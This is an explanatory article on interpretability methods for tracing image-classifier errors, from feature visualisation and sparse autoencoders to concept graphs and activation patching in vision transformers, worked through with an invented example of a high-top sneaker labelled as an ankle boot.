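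The proof rules out a guarantee that visualisations won't mislead people, but it doesn't establish how often they do so for ordinary networks. The layer-by-layer comparison is more relevant there, although it covers only the output units of one network and one visualisation method. A synthetic image could still show the right property while activating the early layers in an unusual way, but an investigator shouldn't assume that the network processes it the way it processes a photograph.

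The baseball experiment is some evidence in favour of visualisations, because it used them to predict how the network would label altered photographs. But Carter and colleagues also had the estimated effects on logits, which pointed directly to "baseball", so the result can't be attributed to the visualisations alone. Geirhos and colleagues recommend visualisations for exploration but not for confirmation, and advise combining them with real images.

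*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) presents another way to manipulate feature visualisations. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) describes a method intended to show what features respond to in natural images, and *VITAL* (2025) describes one intended to make visualisations easier to understand. Clearer pictures alone would not answer the objection, since the network might still process them differently from photographs.

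### One channel, several properties

Even an accurate method can't give a channel a single name if the channel is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to cat and fox faces and to car bodies. Unlike stitching and sharks' teeth, which look alike, cats and cars have little in common. Kim and colleagues attribute the problem to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels, so one channel helps represent several features.

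Suppose a layer has only two channels, A and B. A shaft of strength 2 gives activations of 1.2 in A and 1.6 in B, while a bag handle of strength 2 gives 2.0 in A and 0 in B. The images that activate channel A most would probably show bags. An investigator who named channel A "bag handle" might conclude that the network had detected a handle on the high-top.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the underlying features. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites a list of activations *h* as a list of entries *z*, then uses the entries to reconstruct *h*:

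*z* = max(0, *W* · (*h* − *b*))

*ĥ* = *D* · *z* + *b*′

*W* and *D* are tables of weights, and *b* and *b*′ are lists of constants. Each column of *D* is a direction in activation space, and together these directions form the dictionary. Han and colleagues train the autoencoder to minimise

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ · Σₖ |*z*ₖ|

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises large entries, which pushes many of them to zero.

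In the two-channel example, two dictionaries can reconstruct the shaft exactly. A dictionary with one entry per channel uses values of 1.2 and 1.6, which total 2.8. A dictionary with one entry for shafts and one for handles uses values of 2.0 and 0. The total for a handle is 2.0 with either dictionary, so the penalty is lower overall for the dictionary whose entries match the two properties. The autoencoder can calculate that dictionary's values as 1.25 · B for the shaft and A − 0.75 · B for the handle. Real dictionaries have many more entries than the layer has channels, to make room for the extra features.

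If the autoencoder works on the embedding, an investigator can divide the margin among its entries:

contribution(*k*) = *z*ₖ · Σᵢ [*w*(boot, *i*) − *w*(sneaker, *i*)] · *D*(*i*, *k*)

These contributions don't quite add up to the margin, even with the constants included, because the reconstruction is imperfect. The penalty causes part of the error. With λ = 0.2, the loss for the shaft is lowest when its entry is 1.9 rather than 2.0, which leaves a little of the activation unexplained.

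The separation is also incomplete in practice. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder trained on the final feature stage of a convolutional network that classified aircraft. Several entries corresponded to recognisable parts of aircraft, but polysemantic entries remained, and the activations gave only a rough location. A single name is therefore more likely to fit an autoencoder entry than a channel, but an entry may still need several names.

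### Where a feature fires and what makes it fire

Han and colleagues identified the "roaring face" feature with Causal Feature Explanation, which finds the image patches that activate a feature of a vision transformer. It applies the attribution methods from the previous section to a single entry of a sparse autoencoder instead of a logit. The resulting map gives each patch a score for its effect on that entry.

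They studied the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and trained a separate autoencoder for each layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet. To test the maps, they inserted patches from the original image into a blank one, starting with the highest-scoring patches, and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered faster than when they inserted the patches where the feature had been most active. The best maps came from a form of relevance propagation adapted to attention. In their 2026 extension, Kim and colleagues report that the advantage generally held across layers, and that integrated gradients performed almost as well.

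One feature, named "Despair", was most active on a patch of background floor. The map traced its activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. According to Han and colleagues, the feature fired only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face. Kim and colleagues describe another feature that was most active on patches that seemed arbitrary. Its maps highlighted three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third, so they named it "Three".

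Attribution is even more useful for features of the class token. These features have no active patch to look at, so a ranking of images shows which images activate a feature but not which parts of them matter.

Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and found that the most active patches usually matched the map. They found few mismatches before the ninth layer. Mismatches were most common at layer 22, where they affected about 14% of the features inspected. They acknowledge that these judgements are subjective. The insertion tests show that certain patches are enough to activate a feature on a blank image, but they don't show that those patches are necessary in the original photograph.

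A vision transformer's shaft feature might respond to the canvas above the ankle of the high-top but be most active on the plain backdrop beside the shoe. An investigator who looked only at where the feature was most active might blame the background. A map of which parts of the image activated the feature could correct that mistake.

### Changing a feature and redrawing the image

Even if we know the right patches, we can't tell from them whether height, colour or texture mattered, because features for all three may be active in the same place. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate such properties by changing one feature inside a vision transformer and turning the result back into an image.

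They scale entry *k* by a factor γ and change the activations of a patch to

*h*′ = *h* + (γ − 1) · *z*ₖ · *d*ₖ

where *d*ₖ is the entry's direction in the dictionary. Setting γ to 0 removes the feature and setting it to 2 doubles it. Because the method adds only the change to the original activations, it avoids introducing the autoencoder's other reconstruction errors. It changes the smallest set of patches that contains at least 80% of the feature's activation, with a minimum of four. A separately trained decoder then draws an image from the transformer's final activations.

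In one example, the images that activated a feature most and least suggested that it was related to birds' pale tails. It could also have been responding to the tail's pose or to birds in flight. Increasing the feature made the tail whiter in the redrawn image, which suggested that it was responding to colour.

To test whether such pictures help, Gu and colleagues gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. The images in each pair were similar overall but differed strongly in their activation of the feature. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. These are the results for photographs of North American birds and for ImageNet, using one of the two transformers they tested:

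| Evidence about the feature | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% | 74.1% |
| Most active images | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| Most active and redrawn images | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| Most and least active images | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% | 76.2% |

In seven of eight tests, redrawn images did slightly better than the most and least activating images combined. Adding the least activating images to the most activating ones improved the bird results much more, and it doesn't require a decoder. An investigator naming the shaft feature should therefore also look at shoes that don't activate it.

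The test left out features with more than 20% of their activation on the background, so it provides little evidence about errors caused by scenery. The redrawn images can also mislead. Changing a patch feature moved its measured activation in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time. The figure was 87.0% for class-token features, which the researchers changed indirectly through several patch features. When a change fails, the redrawn image may show something other than the intended feature. Suppressing a feature to see whether the label changes is a separate test that needs no redrawn image.

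### Automatic names and how they fail

A dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, too many for people to examine one by one. One way to name them automatically is to use photographs in which people have outlined the objects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) names each feature after the object category whose outlines contain the largest share of its activation, provided that share is at least half and the feature is active on at least eight images. This rule is easy to check, but it can only produce names from a fixed list. If the list contained "boot" but not "shaft", a feature that responded to shafts might be named "boot", which would make the high-top's error look like a simple failure to recognise sneakers.

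A language model can also name the feature. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), a model receives up to five samples that strongly activate a feature and completes the sentence "this neuron activates for ...". It then uses that description to sort new activating samples from random ones. Its performance is measured by an F1 score, which combines the share of selected samples that were correct with the share of activating samples that the model found. In early results, adding heat maps to the samples typically raised the score by about 0.2. But activating samples can be easy to tell from random ones, so the description "tall dark boot" might score well even if the feature responded only to height.

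In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how such names fail for 16,384 features from a language model. Three experts each labelled a sample of features with the help of several automatic descriptions and scores, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest. Depending on the expert, 45% to 51% of the features had descriptions that matched what activated them. Most of the others had no coherent pattern, so a better description wouldn't have helped. These percentages may not apply to vision models.

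Automatic scores often missed this problem. In a reference set of 233 features, a rule based only on the scores classified 58% of the incoherent ones as well explained. One of the researchers assigned the reference labels in consultation with a second language model, so they were not an independent ground truth. The experts recognised more of the incoherent features, but the labels the classifier extrapolated from their judgements were much less accurate than the ones they assigned by hand.

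The experts noticed some failures only when they compared two features. One feature responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not to "state", which activated a different feature. Each feature's description was accurate, but the division between the features was arbitrary. A vision autoencoder could similarly use one entry for most shafts and another for shafts on canvas shoes. An investigator who looked up "high shaft" would then find little activation for the high-top and might wrongly rule out its shaft as the cause.

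## How was that feature built up in earlier layers?

Suppose an investigator has looked at enough images to be fairly sure that channel 417 responds to tall shafts. The network calculates that channel from the channels in the layer before it, so the investigator next looks for the ones that made it respond to a canvas sneaker. The answer suggests which other shoes the network may mislabel. If the eyelets running up the ankle activated channel 417, the network may make the same mistake with any sneaker that laces high. If two long vertical edges were enough, it might also mislabel a low-cut sneaker photographed in front of a table leg.

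### Reading the weights between two channels

The most direct method is to look at the weights. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, compare a network to a compiled computer program whose instructions are the weights. The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional table, indexed by horizontal position in the filter, vertical position in the filter, earlier channel and later channel. Choosing one earlier and one later channel leaves a small grid of numbers. Activity in the earlier channel excites the later channel at positions where the number is positive and inhibits it where the number is negative.

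In the invented network, the grid that connects a channel for eyelets to channel 417 might look like this:

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Middle | −0.3 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Bottom | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

Three eyelets in a vertical line, each with an activation of 1, add 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.6 to the sum that determines channel 417's activation. Three in a horizontal line add −0.3 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0. Eyelets therefore excite the channel when they run up the ankle, as they do on both a lace-up boot and a high-top.

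The grid is only informative if the investigator knows what both channels respond to. Voss and colleagues usually place a feature visualisation next to each channel, and compare these pictures to the variable names a programmer assigns when decoding an unfamiliar program. The drawbacks of feature visualisation therefore apply here too, and an investigator who misidentifies what either channel responds to will misunderstand the connection between them.

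They also combined the weights from all the earlier channels at each position of a filter and synthesised an image for each combination. For a channel in InceptionV1 that responds to cars, the images showed windows in the upper positions and wheels in the lower ones. This gives a quick overview of a filter, but it fails when one position responds to several unrelated things.

A channel can have hundreds of inputs, so Voss and colleagues generally look at the largest weights. They don't know how much the many small weights matter. To trace a single error, the investigator also has to multiply the weights by the activations, as in the last layer.

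### Why distant layers need an approximation

A single set of weights connects each layer to the next, but not layers that are further apart. The signal passes through non-linear functions on the way, so the effect of an early channel on a late one can change from image to image. Voss and colleagues approximate this effect by multiplying the weights of successive layers, either ignoring the non-linear functions or replacing them with the closest linear ones. They call the results "expanded weights".

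Expanded weights can reveal a simple pattern behind several connections. One channel in InceptionV1 responded to black-and-white centres, and its strongest inputs were five channels that distinguished black and white from colour. Expanding the weights one layer further back showed that these inputs together detected a lack of colour in the centre.

The approximation fails when the non-linear functions do important work. Suppose *L* and *R* measure the amount of fine texture on either side of a line, and a later channel detects a boundary between textured and smooth areas in either direction:

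*out* = max(0, *L* − *R*) + max(0, *R* − *L*)

If one side has a texture of 1 and the other has 0, the output is 1. Without the two maximum functions, the formula becomes (*L* − *R*) + (*R* − *L*), which is always zero. The expanded weights would therefore make texture appear to have no influence on the channel, even though the channel responds only to texture. Voss and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in InceptionV1's boundary detectors.

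One remedy they suggest is to calculate the gradient for a particular image. Here, the gradient with respect to *L* is 1 when the left side has more texture and −1 when the right side has more. A trace of one mistake should therefore use connections measured on the misclassified image.

### Three earlier ways of drawing the paths

Several tools automate this work by drawing the features as nodes of a graph and their influence on one another as edges. Three of them are Summit, from Hohman, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Summit*; concept relevance propagation, from Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*; and the Visual Concept Connectome, from Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*. Their graphs look alike, but the nodes and edges have different meanings:

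| Tool | Node | Edge | Describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit | A channel that is often among the most active for a class | The number of images in which one channel strongly influenced the next | A class |
| Concept relevance propagation | A channel | The relevance that a later channel passes back to an earlier one | One image |
| Visual Concept Connectome | The average of a cluster of similar image segments | The share of segments in which the earlier concept moves the activations towards the later one | A class |

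Summit measures one channel's influence on another by applying the grid of weights between them to the earlier channel's activations and taking the highest value in the result. For each later channel, it records the five earlier channels with the highest values. It repeats this for every image in a class, then uses a standard ranking algorithm to select the most important channels.

In InceptionV1, the graph for the tench, a yellow-brown fish, surprisingly contained features for fingers, hands and people in the early layers, while the first features for fish and scales appeared only in a middle layer. Most of the photographs labelled "tench" showed someone holding the fish. Hohman and colleagues also compared the graphs for black bears and brown bears, which shared many features until later layers separated them by the colour of their fur and faces. A similar comparison of "sneaker" and "ankle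 boot" could show where their features diverge.

Summit is less suitable for explaining a single mistake. Although the method can run on one image, it counts strong activations and influences without measuring their effect on a logit. Hohman and colleagues found five channels that activated strongly regardless of the subject, including one that responded to the frame of the image. The researchers removed these channels, which had looked important for many classes, and recalculated the graphs. Inhibitory connections will also rarely appear, because Summit uses the highest value. If the network made its error because something failed to suppress channel 417, Summit would probably miss it.

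Concept relevance propagation builds on layer-wise relevance propagation. To connect channel *j* with an earlier channel *i*, it adds up the relevance that passes between them at every position:

*R*(*i* ← *j*) = Σ [*z*(*i*, *j*) / *z*(*j*)] · *R*(*j*)

Here, *z*(*j*) is the weighted sum that channel *j* receives, *z*(*i*, *j*) is the part supplied by channel *i*, and *R*(*j*) is channel *j*'s relevance. Suppose, for simplicity, that the high-top's shaft feature occupies one position and receives 1.6 from eyelets and 0.4 from vertical edges. If its relevance is 3.40, its contribution to the margin, the method assigns 1.6/2.0 of that, or 2.72, to the eyelets and 0.68 to the edges. To follow one feature without mixing in others, the method sets the relevance of the other channels in that layer to zero before continuing backwards.

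Achtibat and colleagues applied this to a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, and traced a channel they named "animal on branch" back to features for horizontal wood, knobbly brown surfaces, colourful feathers and colourful threads. The graph shows what activated the channel in this photograph, but other combinations of features might activate it in other photographs.

Relevance can also distinguish features that look interchangeable from their activations. Achtibat and colleagues examined four channels that all responded to buttons. In a photograph of a remote control, two channels for round buttons supported the label "remote control", while one for keyboard layouts counted against it. In a photograph of a laptop, these effects were almost exactly reversed for the label "laptop". Two channels that respond to the ankle of a high-top shoe could likewise support opposite labels.

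These graphs treat each channel as one concept, although a channel may respond to several. The Visual Concept Connectome avoids this assumption by grouping activation vectors. It takes 50 images of a class and divides them into segments based on the network's activations, starting with large regions in the last layer and subdividing them in earlier ones. It then blanks out everything outside each segment, runs the segment through the network and groups similar activation vectors with k-means, which represents each cluster by its average.

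To draw an edge, the tool finds the direction in activation space that separates an earlier concept from random images. It then tests whether a small step in that direction would bring the network's later activations closer to the later concept. An edge of 0.9 means that the step would have this effect for 90% of the later concept's segments. Because a tiny effect counts as much as a large one, the edge doesn't measure how much of the later concept came from the earlier one.

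Kowal and colleagues used their graphs to study two errors by ResNet-50. In the first, the network labelled a tricycle "rickshaw". They divided the photograph into segments and compared each with the concepts in the graphs for both classes. The wheel and handlebars were closer to tricycle concepts, but from the second of the four selected layers onwards, the background and a collapsible hood were closer to rickshaw concepts. In the second error, the network labelled a church "vault". The door matched a church concept, while the areas around it matched vault concepts.

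The hood is a plausible cause, and the graph suggests where the confusion began. But Kowal and colleagues matched the segments by distance, didn't test whether removing the hood would change the label, and say only that these concepts may have caused the error. Their tests of the method are also stronger for nodes than for edges. Accuracy fell faster when they suppressed discovered concepts than when they suppressed random directions. For edges, they found that concepts with stronger paths to a class tended to have higher total logits for it, but that total is summed over all a concept's segments, so it also depends on how many segments the concept has.

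The last layer may also be too coarse to explain some confusions. It typically contained about two concepts per class, often one for the object and one for the background. A graph with one node for "shoe" and one for "backdrop" couldn't distinguish a high-top's shaft from its toe cap.

### The Interlayer Concept Graph

Kim and colleagues, who developed Sharing Ratio Decomposition, combine clustered concepts with a trace of a single image. Their Interlayer Concept Graph connects concept vectors in one layer to those in a later one and labels each concept with the pixels that produced it.

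The method first collects activation vectors, each containing all the channels at one position. For each layer, it samples one vector from each of 50,000 images, favouring positions that contribute more to the output so that the sample isn't mostly sky and grass. Bisecting k-means then splits the vectors into two clusters and keeps splitting clusters until it has the required number. The average of each cluster becomes a concept vector *v*ⱼ.

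Kim and colleagues used eight times as many concepts as the layer had channels. The last block of ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, so it would have 16,384 concepts. If they clustered only the 50,000 sampled vectors, each concept in that block is an average of about three vectors. Such a small cluster is easy to inspect, but it may describe a few photographs better than it describes a general property of shoes or cats.

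The next step rewrites each activation vector *x*ₚ in the image under investigation as a mixture of concepts:

*x*ₚ = Σⱼ *u*(*p*, *j*) · *v*ⱼ + εₚ

The coefficient *u*(*p*, *j*) is the amount of concept *j* at position *p*, and εₚ is whatever the mixture fails to reproduce. The method finds the coefficients with Lasso regression, which minimises

½ ‖*x*ₚ − Σⱼ *u*(*p*, *j*) · *v*ⱼ‖² + λ · Σⱼ |*u*(*p*, *j*)|

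The second term sets most coefficients to zero, as in a sparse autoencoder. The graph's nodes are the concepts whose coefficients contribute most to a class's logit.

To connect an earlier layer to a later one, the method discards the remainders εₚ and runs the reconstructed activations through only the layers in between. This gives a new vector *x̃*ᵢ at each position *i* of the later layer. The method then calculates how well these vectors align with a later concept *t*:

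*S*(*t*) = Σᵢ *u*(*i*, *t*) · cos(*x̃*ᵢ, *v*ₜ)

The cosine is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Weighting it by *u*(*i*, *t*) gives more importance to positions where the later concept is strong.

The edge from an earlier concept *q* to the later concept *t* is the share of this score that integrated gradients assigns to *q*:

edge(*q* → *t*) = Σₚ *u*(*p*, *q*) · ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(α · *X̂*)/∂*u*(*p*, *q*) dα

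where *X̂* stands for all the reconstructed activations of the earlier layer. This is the calculation that divided a margin among pixels, except that it fades in a mixture of concepts instead of a picture. Kim and colleagues chose integrated gradients because it did best in a test that added and removed earlier concepts.

Using the cosine keeps differences in the overall size of activations from distorting the score, but it also changes what an edge means. Suppose a shaft concept points along (1, 0). Eyelets add (4, 0) to the later activation and canvas texture adds (0, 3), giving (4, 3), which has a length of 5 and a cosine of 0.8 with the shaft concept. Without the canvas, the cosine would be 1, so the canvas lowers the score even though the shaft component stays at 4. If only the eyelets were present, doubling their effect would leave the cosine at 1.

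The margin does depend on size, so halving the high-top's shaft activation would halve the shaft's contribution of 3.40. A thick edge to "high shaft" therefore identifies a feature that made the later activations look more like a shaft, but it doesn't show how much of the 3.40 that feature supplied.

### A tiger cat labelled "boxer dog"

Kim and colleagues used the graph to investigate a photograph of a tiger cat that a network labelled "boxer". Their published drawing covers the top three layers and shows two competing routes.

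One route starts in the lower half of the photograph, with concepts that Kim and colleagues named "striped feline face", "striped feline legs" and "striped cat face". These feed a "striped feline" concept, which supports the concepts for both "tiger cat" and "tiger". Those two differ only in how strongly "striped feline" supports them. The other starts in the upper half and leads through concepts for boxer dogs to the wrong label. The researchers conclude that the network failed to resolve the conflict between the two sets of features.

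An attribution map for "boxer" could highlight the upper half of the image, but the graph also suggests which intermediate concepts that half activated, and that the network had detected the cat. The error therefore probably comes from whatever activated the boxer concepts rather than from a general failure to recognise striped cats. An investigator would next need to check whether the upper half contains a dog. If it does, the network may have correctly named a second object, and the image would be one of the many in ImageNet that show several things but have only one label.

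In the second case, Kim and colleagues altered a photograph of a border collie with an adversarial attack, a small, calculated change to the pixels, and the network labelled it "sea slug". According to the graph, the attack used a black-and-white stripe concept from the dog's fur and added a weak concept for a sea slug's wrinkles. Together, these produced a strong sea slug concept in a later layer. The researchers knew that the attack had caused the error, but they had no independent record of its route through the network, so the case can't confirm that the graph shows the right one.

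Each case is a single example that the researchers interpreted by eye, using concept names they chose themselves. They didn't report how often similar graphs would explain other mistakes, or compare the tiger cat with correctly labelled ones. If boxer concepts are just as active in many of those, their presence doesn't explain why the network got this photograph wrong. The researchers also selected the graph's nodes by their contributions to a single logit rather than to the margin.

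### How much the concepts leave out

The graph traces the reconstructed activations, so how accurately it explains an error depends on how closely they match the real ones. Kim and colleagues measured the relative error, the length of the remainder divided by the length of the original vector. Perfect reconstruction scores 0, and replacing every vector with zeros scores 1. Across eight blocks of ResNet-50, bisecting k-means scored between 0.37 and 0.69. Squaring these figures suggests that the remainder typically accounted for between 13% and 47% of a vector's squared length.

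The alternatives mostly did worse than k-means. Classical dictionary learning, another way of finding recurring directions, scored between 0.60 and 0.82 in the six blocks where the researchers ran it. Their sparse autoencoders did slightly better than k-means in the last two blocks tested, with 0.51 and 0.48, but scored between 1.25 and 1.90 in the other six. A score above 1 is worse than reconstructing nothing, which suggests that those autoencoders fitted the activations poorly.

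The footwear table shows why even a smaller error can matter. The high-top's four activations, 2.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 0.8, form a vector of length about 2.89. Suppose the concepts reproduce everything except 0.6 of the shaft activation. The relative error is 0.6/2.89, or 0.21, well below the best result for k-means. But the shaft now contributes 1.4 × 1.7 = 2.38 to the margin instead of 3.40, and the margin falls from 0.96 to −0.06. A network given the reconstructed activations would label the shoe "sneaker", so the graph would trace a computation in which the misclassification no longer occurred.

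This example puts the whole error in the direction that affects the margin most. In a layer with thousands of channels, much of the remainder may lie in directions that hardly affect the margin, so a relative error of 0.5 doesn't mean half the explanation is missing. But the deciding evidence may still lie in the remainder, particularly when the margin is small.

The drawing also omits most of the concepts in the mixture. In the last block of ResNet-50, Lasso set about 99.4% of the coefficients to zero, which leaves roughly 105 of 16,384 concepts at each position. The main graph that Kim and colleagues published shows the top five for each class and three shared ones. Long routes are also less exact, because the method reconstructs the activations again at each layer. The output of one edge therefore does not exactly match the starting point of the next.

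To check the tiger cat explanation, an investigator could first run the rest of the network on the reconstructed activations and see whether it still predicts "boxer". If it does, the investigator could subtract the boxer concepts from the original activations, leaving the remainder in place, and see whether the margin over "tiger cat" falls further than when other concepts of similar size are subtracted. Kim and colleagues report neither check for this photograph. They describe the framework as a way to generate plausible explanations, do not claim formal causal identification, and list stronger tests by intervention as future work.

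## How are errors traced through vision transformers?

Most of the graphs in the previous section come from convolutional networks. Paths through a vision transformer are harder to follow because attention can link any two patches, and the links change from picture to picture. A route that carried the signal from an eyelet in one photograph may carry almost nothing in the next. There are also far more routes to check. ViT-B, a common medium-sized model, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. For a picture cut into 196 patches, plus the class token, these heads can form about 5.6 million links between positions.

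The residual stream makes errors easier to trace because it is a running sum, so the input to any component has one term for each earlier component. An investigator can change one of these terms in the input to a single component and leave it unchanged for all the others. This isolates the connection between two components, such as a head in layer 3 and the MLP in layer 8.

### Activation patching

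Activation patching measures what a connection does by replacing its signal with the signal from another picture. It needs a "clean" picture *x*, which contains the thing of interest, and a "corrupted" picture *x̃*, which lacks it but is otherwise similar. The investigator runs the network on both and records the output *r*ᵤ of every component *u*. The input to a later component *v* then becomes

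input(*v*) = Σᵤ [*i*(*u*, *v*) · *r*ᵤ(*x*) + (1 − *i*(*u*, *v*)) · *r*ᵤ(*x̃*)]

where *i*(*u*, *v*) is 1 for connections that keep their clean signal and 0 for those that receive the corrupted one.

Suppose three components of a transformer contribute 1.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to the high-top's shaft activation of 2.0. In a photograph edited to give the shoe a low collar, they contribute 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. Patching only the first component's connection to the last layer replaces 1.3 with 0.2, which lowers the activation to 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9. Each unit of shaft activation adds 1.7 to the margin of "ankle boot" over "sneaker", so the margin falls from 0.96 to −0.91 and the label changes to "sneaker". Patching only the second connection lowers the margin to 0.79, and the label remains "ankle boot". The example leaves out the normalisation that real transformers apply before the last layer.

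The result depends on how the picture was corrupted. If the edit removed the laces as well as the shaft, the test would measure their combined effect.

### Finding the connections that recognise a class

Żukowska and colleagues use activation patching in Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery), which searches for a small set of connections that is enough to recognise a class. They pair each clean photograph with a corrupted copy in which software has replaced the main object with plausible scenery and left the background unchanged.

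To keep the search practical, Vi-CD treats all the heads in a layer as having one shared input but separate outputs. This divides the number of connections by roughly the number of heads, leaving about 2,000 in ViT-B. Vi-CD then replaces each connection's clean signal in turn with the corrupted one. If the target logit barely changes, the connection stays patched while the search continues. Otherwise, it becomes part of the circuit.

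On ViT-B, the resulting circuits recognised their classes with near-perfect accuracy while keeping fewer than 10% of the connections. The best competing method, which uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect, needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. Accuracy here is how often a circuit recognises pictures of its own class, so a circuit that gave every picture that class's label would also score well. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that a circuit can reject other classes.

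The circuits also vary with the sample of pictures used to find them. When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for the same class with different samples of 128 pictures, the Jaccard similarity between circuits was 0.6 to 0.8. At a similarity of 0.7, two circuits of 200 connections would share about 165. Connections from attention heads varied most, and larger samples gave more consistent circuits. The researchers attribute the variation to redundancy, meaning that several partly overlapping sets of connections can perform the same function. They suggest thinking of a distribution of circuits rather than a single correct one.

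Circuits for related classes, such as two breeds of corgi, shared more connections than circuits for unrelated ones. If an investigator found one circuit for "sneaker" and one for "ankle boot", some of the connections found only in the second could reflect the choice of pictures rather than the source of the confusion. Repeating the search for each class with different pictures would show whether the circuits differ more between the classes than within them.

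### Text that changes the label

Żukowska and colleagues also traced a real kind of error in an open version of CLIP. Writing a word on a photograph can make CLIP give that word as the label, whatever the picture shows. To find the connections that carried the effect of the text, they used the photograph with the text as the clean picture and the same photograph without it as the corrupted one.

They then weakened that effect. For each component in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its normalised activations with and without text, which gave a direction *v*. When the network processed a new picture, they changed each activation *h* to

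*h*′ = *h* − α · max(0, *c*) · *v*, with *c* = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

Here, *c* measures how much of the text direction the activation contains, and α sets the strength of the change. Activations that point away from the text direction do not change.

| Text overlay | Written word becomes the label | Accuracy without text | Accuracy with text |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 57.0% → 55.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% |
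| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 34.7% → 49.1% |
| Words around the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 57.1% → 49.9% | 34.4% → 45.0% |

The researchers chose the suppression strength at which the written word succeeded about 90% less often, so the size of that drop is partly a result of their choice. The small loss of accuracy is more informative. Suppressing a large word lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.2 percentage points, although suppressing text around the border lowered it more. The researchers also selected 13 words that worked well as attacks, so the starting success rates are higher than they would be for arbitrary words such as "projectile", which almost never became the label.

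Changing the same number of random connections reduced the effect of the text much less than changing the circuit's connections did, which supports the trace. Changing only connections outside the circuit sometimes increased the effect. In a separate test, the researchers used circuits for weapons to reduce how often CLIP matched harmless pictures with captions that mentioned danger. The share of such matches fell from 11.7% to about 5%, but changing random connections also reduced it to about 9%, so part of the improvement came from disturbing the network, whichever connections were changed.

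### Can Vi-CD explain a confusion between similar classes?

Żukowska and colleagues write in their introduction that switching off circuits can also correct misclassifications between easily confused classes. This claim is the most relevant to the high-top, but the paper gives no figures for it in the main experiments or the appendices. The closest experiment used correctly classified pictures of two classes to search for circuits that distinguish them. These circuits overlapped strongly with the circuits for the individual classes, which does little to explain how one class is mistaken for the other.

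Vi-CD extracts its class circuits only from pictures that the network classified correctly, which further limits their use for tracing errors. A sneaker circuit would show how the network recognises the sneakers it gets right, but it might not include the connections that led the network to call a high-top a boot.

The second problem is that the background is the same in both pictures. A connection that carries only background information has nearly the same signal for both, so patching it has almost no effect and Vi-CD leaves it out. The researchers intended this, because they wanted circuits that respond to the object. But if the high-top's label came from a muddy path behind the shoe, the circuit would omit the cause.

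The experiment with text avoids both limitations because it starts from the pictures that produce the error and changes the suspected cause. The same design could work for footwear. An investigator could use misclassified high-tops as the clean pictures, edit their shafts to make the corrupted ones, and keep the connections that most affect the margin. A second set with edited backgrounds would test the muddy path. Żukowska and colleagues didn't try this, and it requires the investigator to already suspect a cause.

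### Replacing activations with sparse features

Vi-CD identifies which heads and MLPs pass information to each other, but not what that information is. A connection between two heads might carry information about shafts, laces and colour at once. Replacement models address this by rewriting the network's activations as sparse features, the kind a sparse autoencoder finds, and tracing how one feature influences the next.

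*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) traces features through the residual stream. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder for every layer of three vision transformers and labelled about 6,600 features by hand. They then built a graph that links features in neighbouring layers and skips the attention heads and MLPs in between. They averaged each feature over all positions in the image, so the graph is small enough to read and takes only seconds to compute.

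The strength of a link from feature *u* to a later feature *d* is

importance(*u* → *d*) = (∂*m*/∂*d*) · (∂*d*/∂*u*) · (*u* − *u*′)

where *m* is the quantity under investigation and *u*′ is the feature's median activation across the dataset. Suppose that an eyelet feature has an activation of 1.5 in the high-top and a median of 0.5. If each extra unit adds 0.8 to the shaft feature, and each unit of shaft adds 1.7 to the margin, the importance of the link is 1.7 × 0.8 × 1.0 = 1.36. This is an estimate from gradients, so it can be wrong if the network responds differently to a large change than to a small one.

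The researchers used a class's logit minus the average logit of all classes as *m*. For the high-top, the margin over "sneaker" would be a better choice.

To build a circuit, the method picks the most important features in the last layer, then those in the previous layer with the strongest links to them, and so on. For a picture of a Granny Smith apple, it found features for green in the early layers, then round shapes, then round fruit and finally the apple itself.

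Across circuits of different sizes, the selected features preserved an average of 94.1% of *m* in the ordinary vision transformer, compared with 30.2% for random features. The evidence for the links is weaker. Removing a circuit's features from one layer reduced the activations of its later features by 54.5%, compared with 35.6% for random circuits, so much of the effect didn't depend on choosing the right features.

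### The error term

The residual replacement model keeps whatever the sparse autoencoder fails to reproduce as an extra node in each layer:

ε = *x* − *x̂*

where *x* is the real activation and *x̂* the reconstruction. The two parts still add up to the original, so the graph doesn't lose what the features fail to describe. The Interlayer Concept Graph, by contrast, discards its remainder before calculating the links.

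In the earlier footwear example, the concepts missed 0.6 of the shaft activation, and the misclassification disappeared from the trace. With an error node, the missing part stays in the graph and contributes 0.6 × 1.7 = 1.02, so the network the graph describes still makes the mistake. But this unnamed node contributes more than the margin, so the investigator knows that the explanation is missing something decisive, but not what it is.

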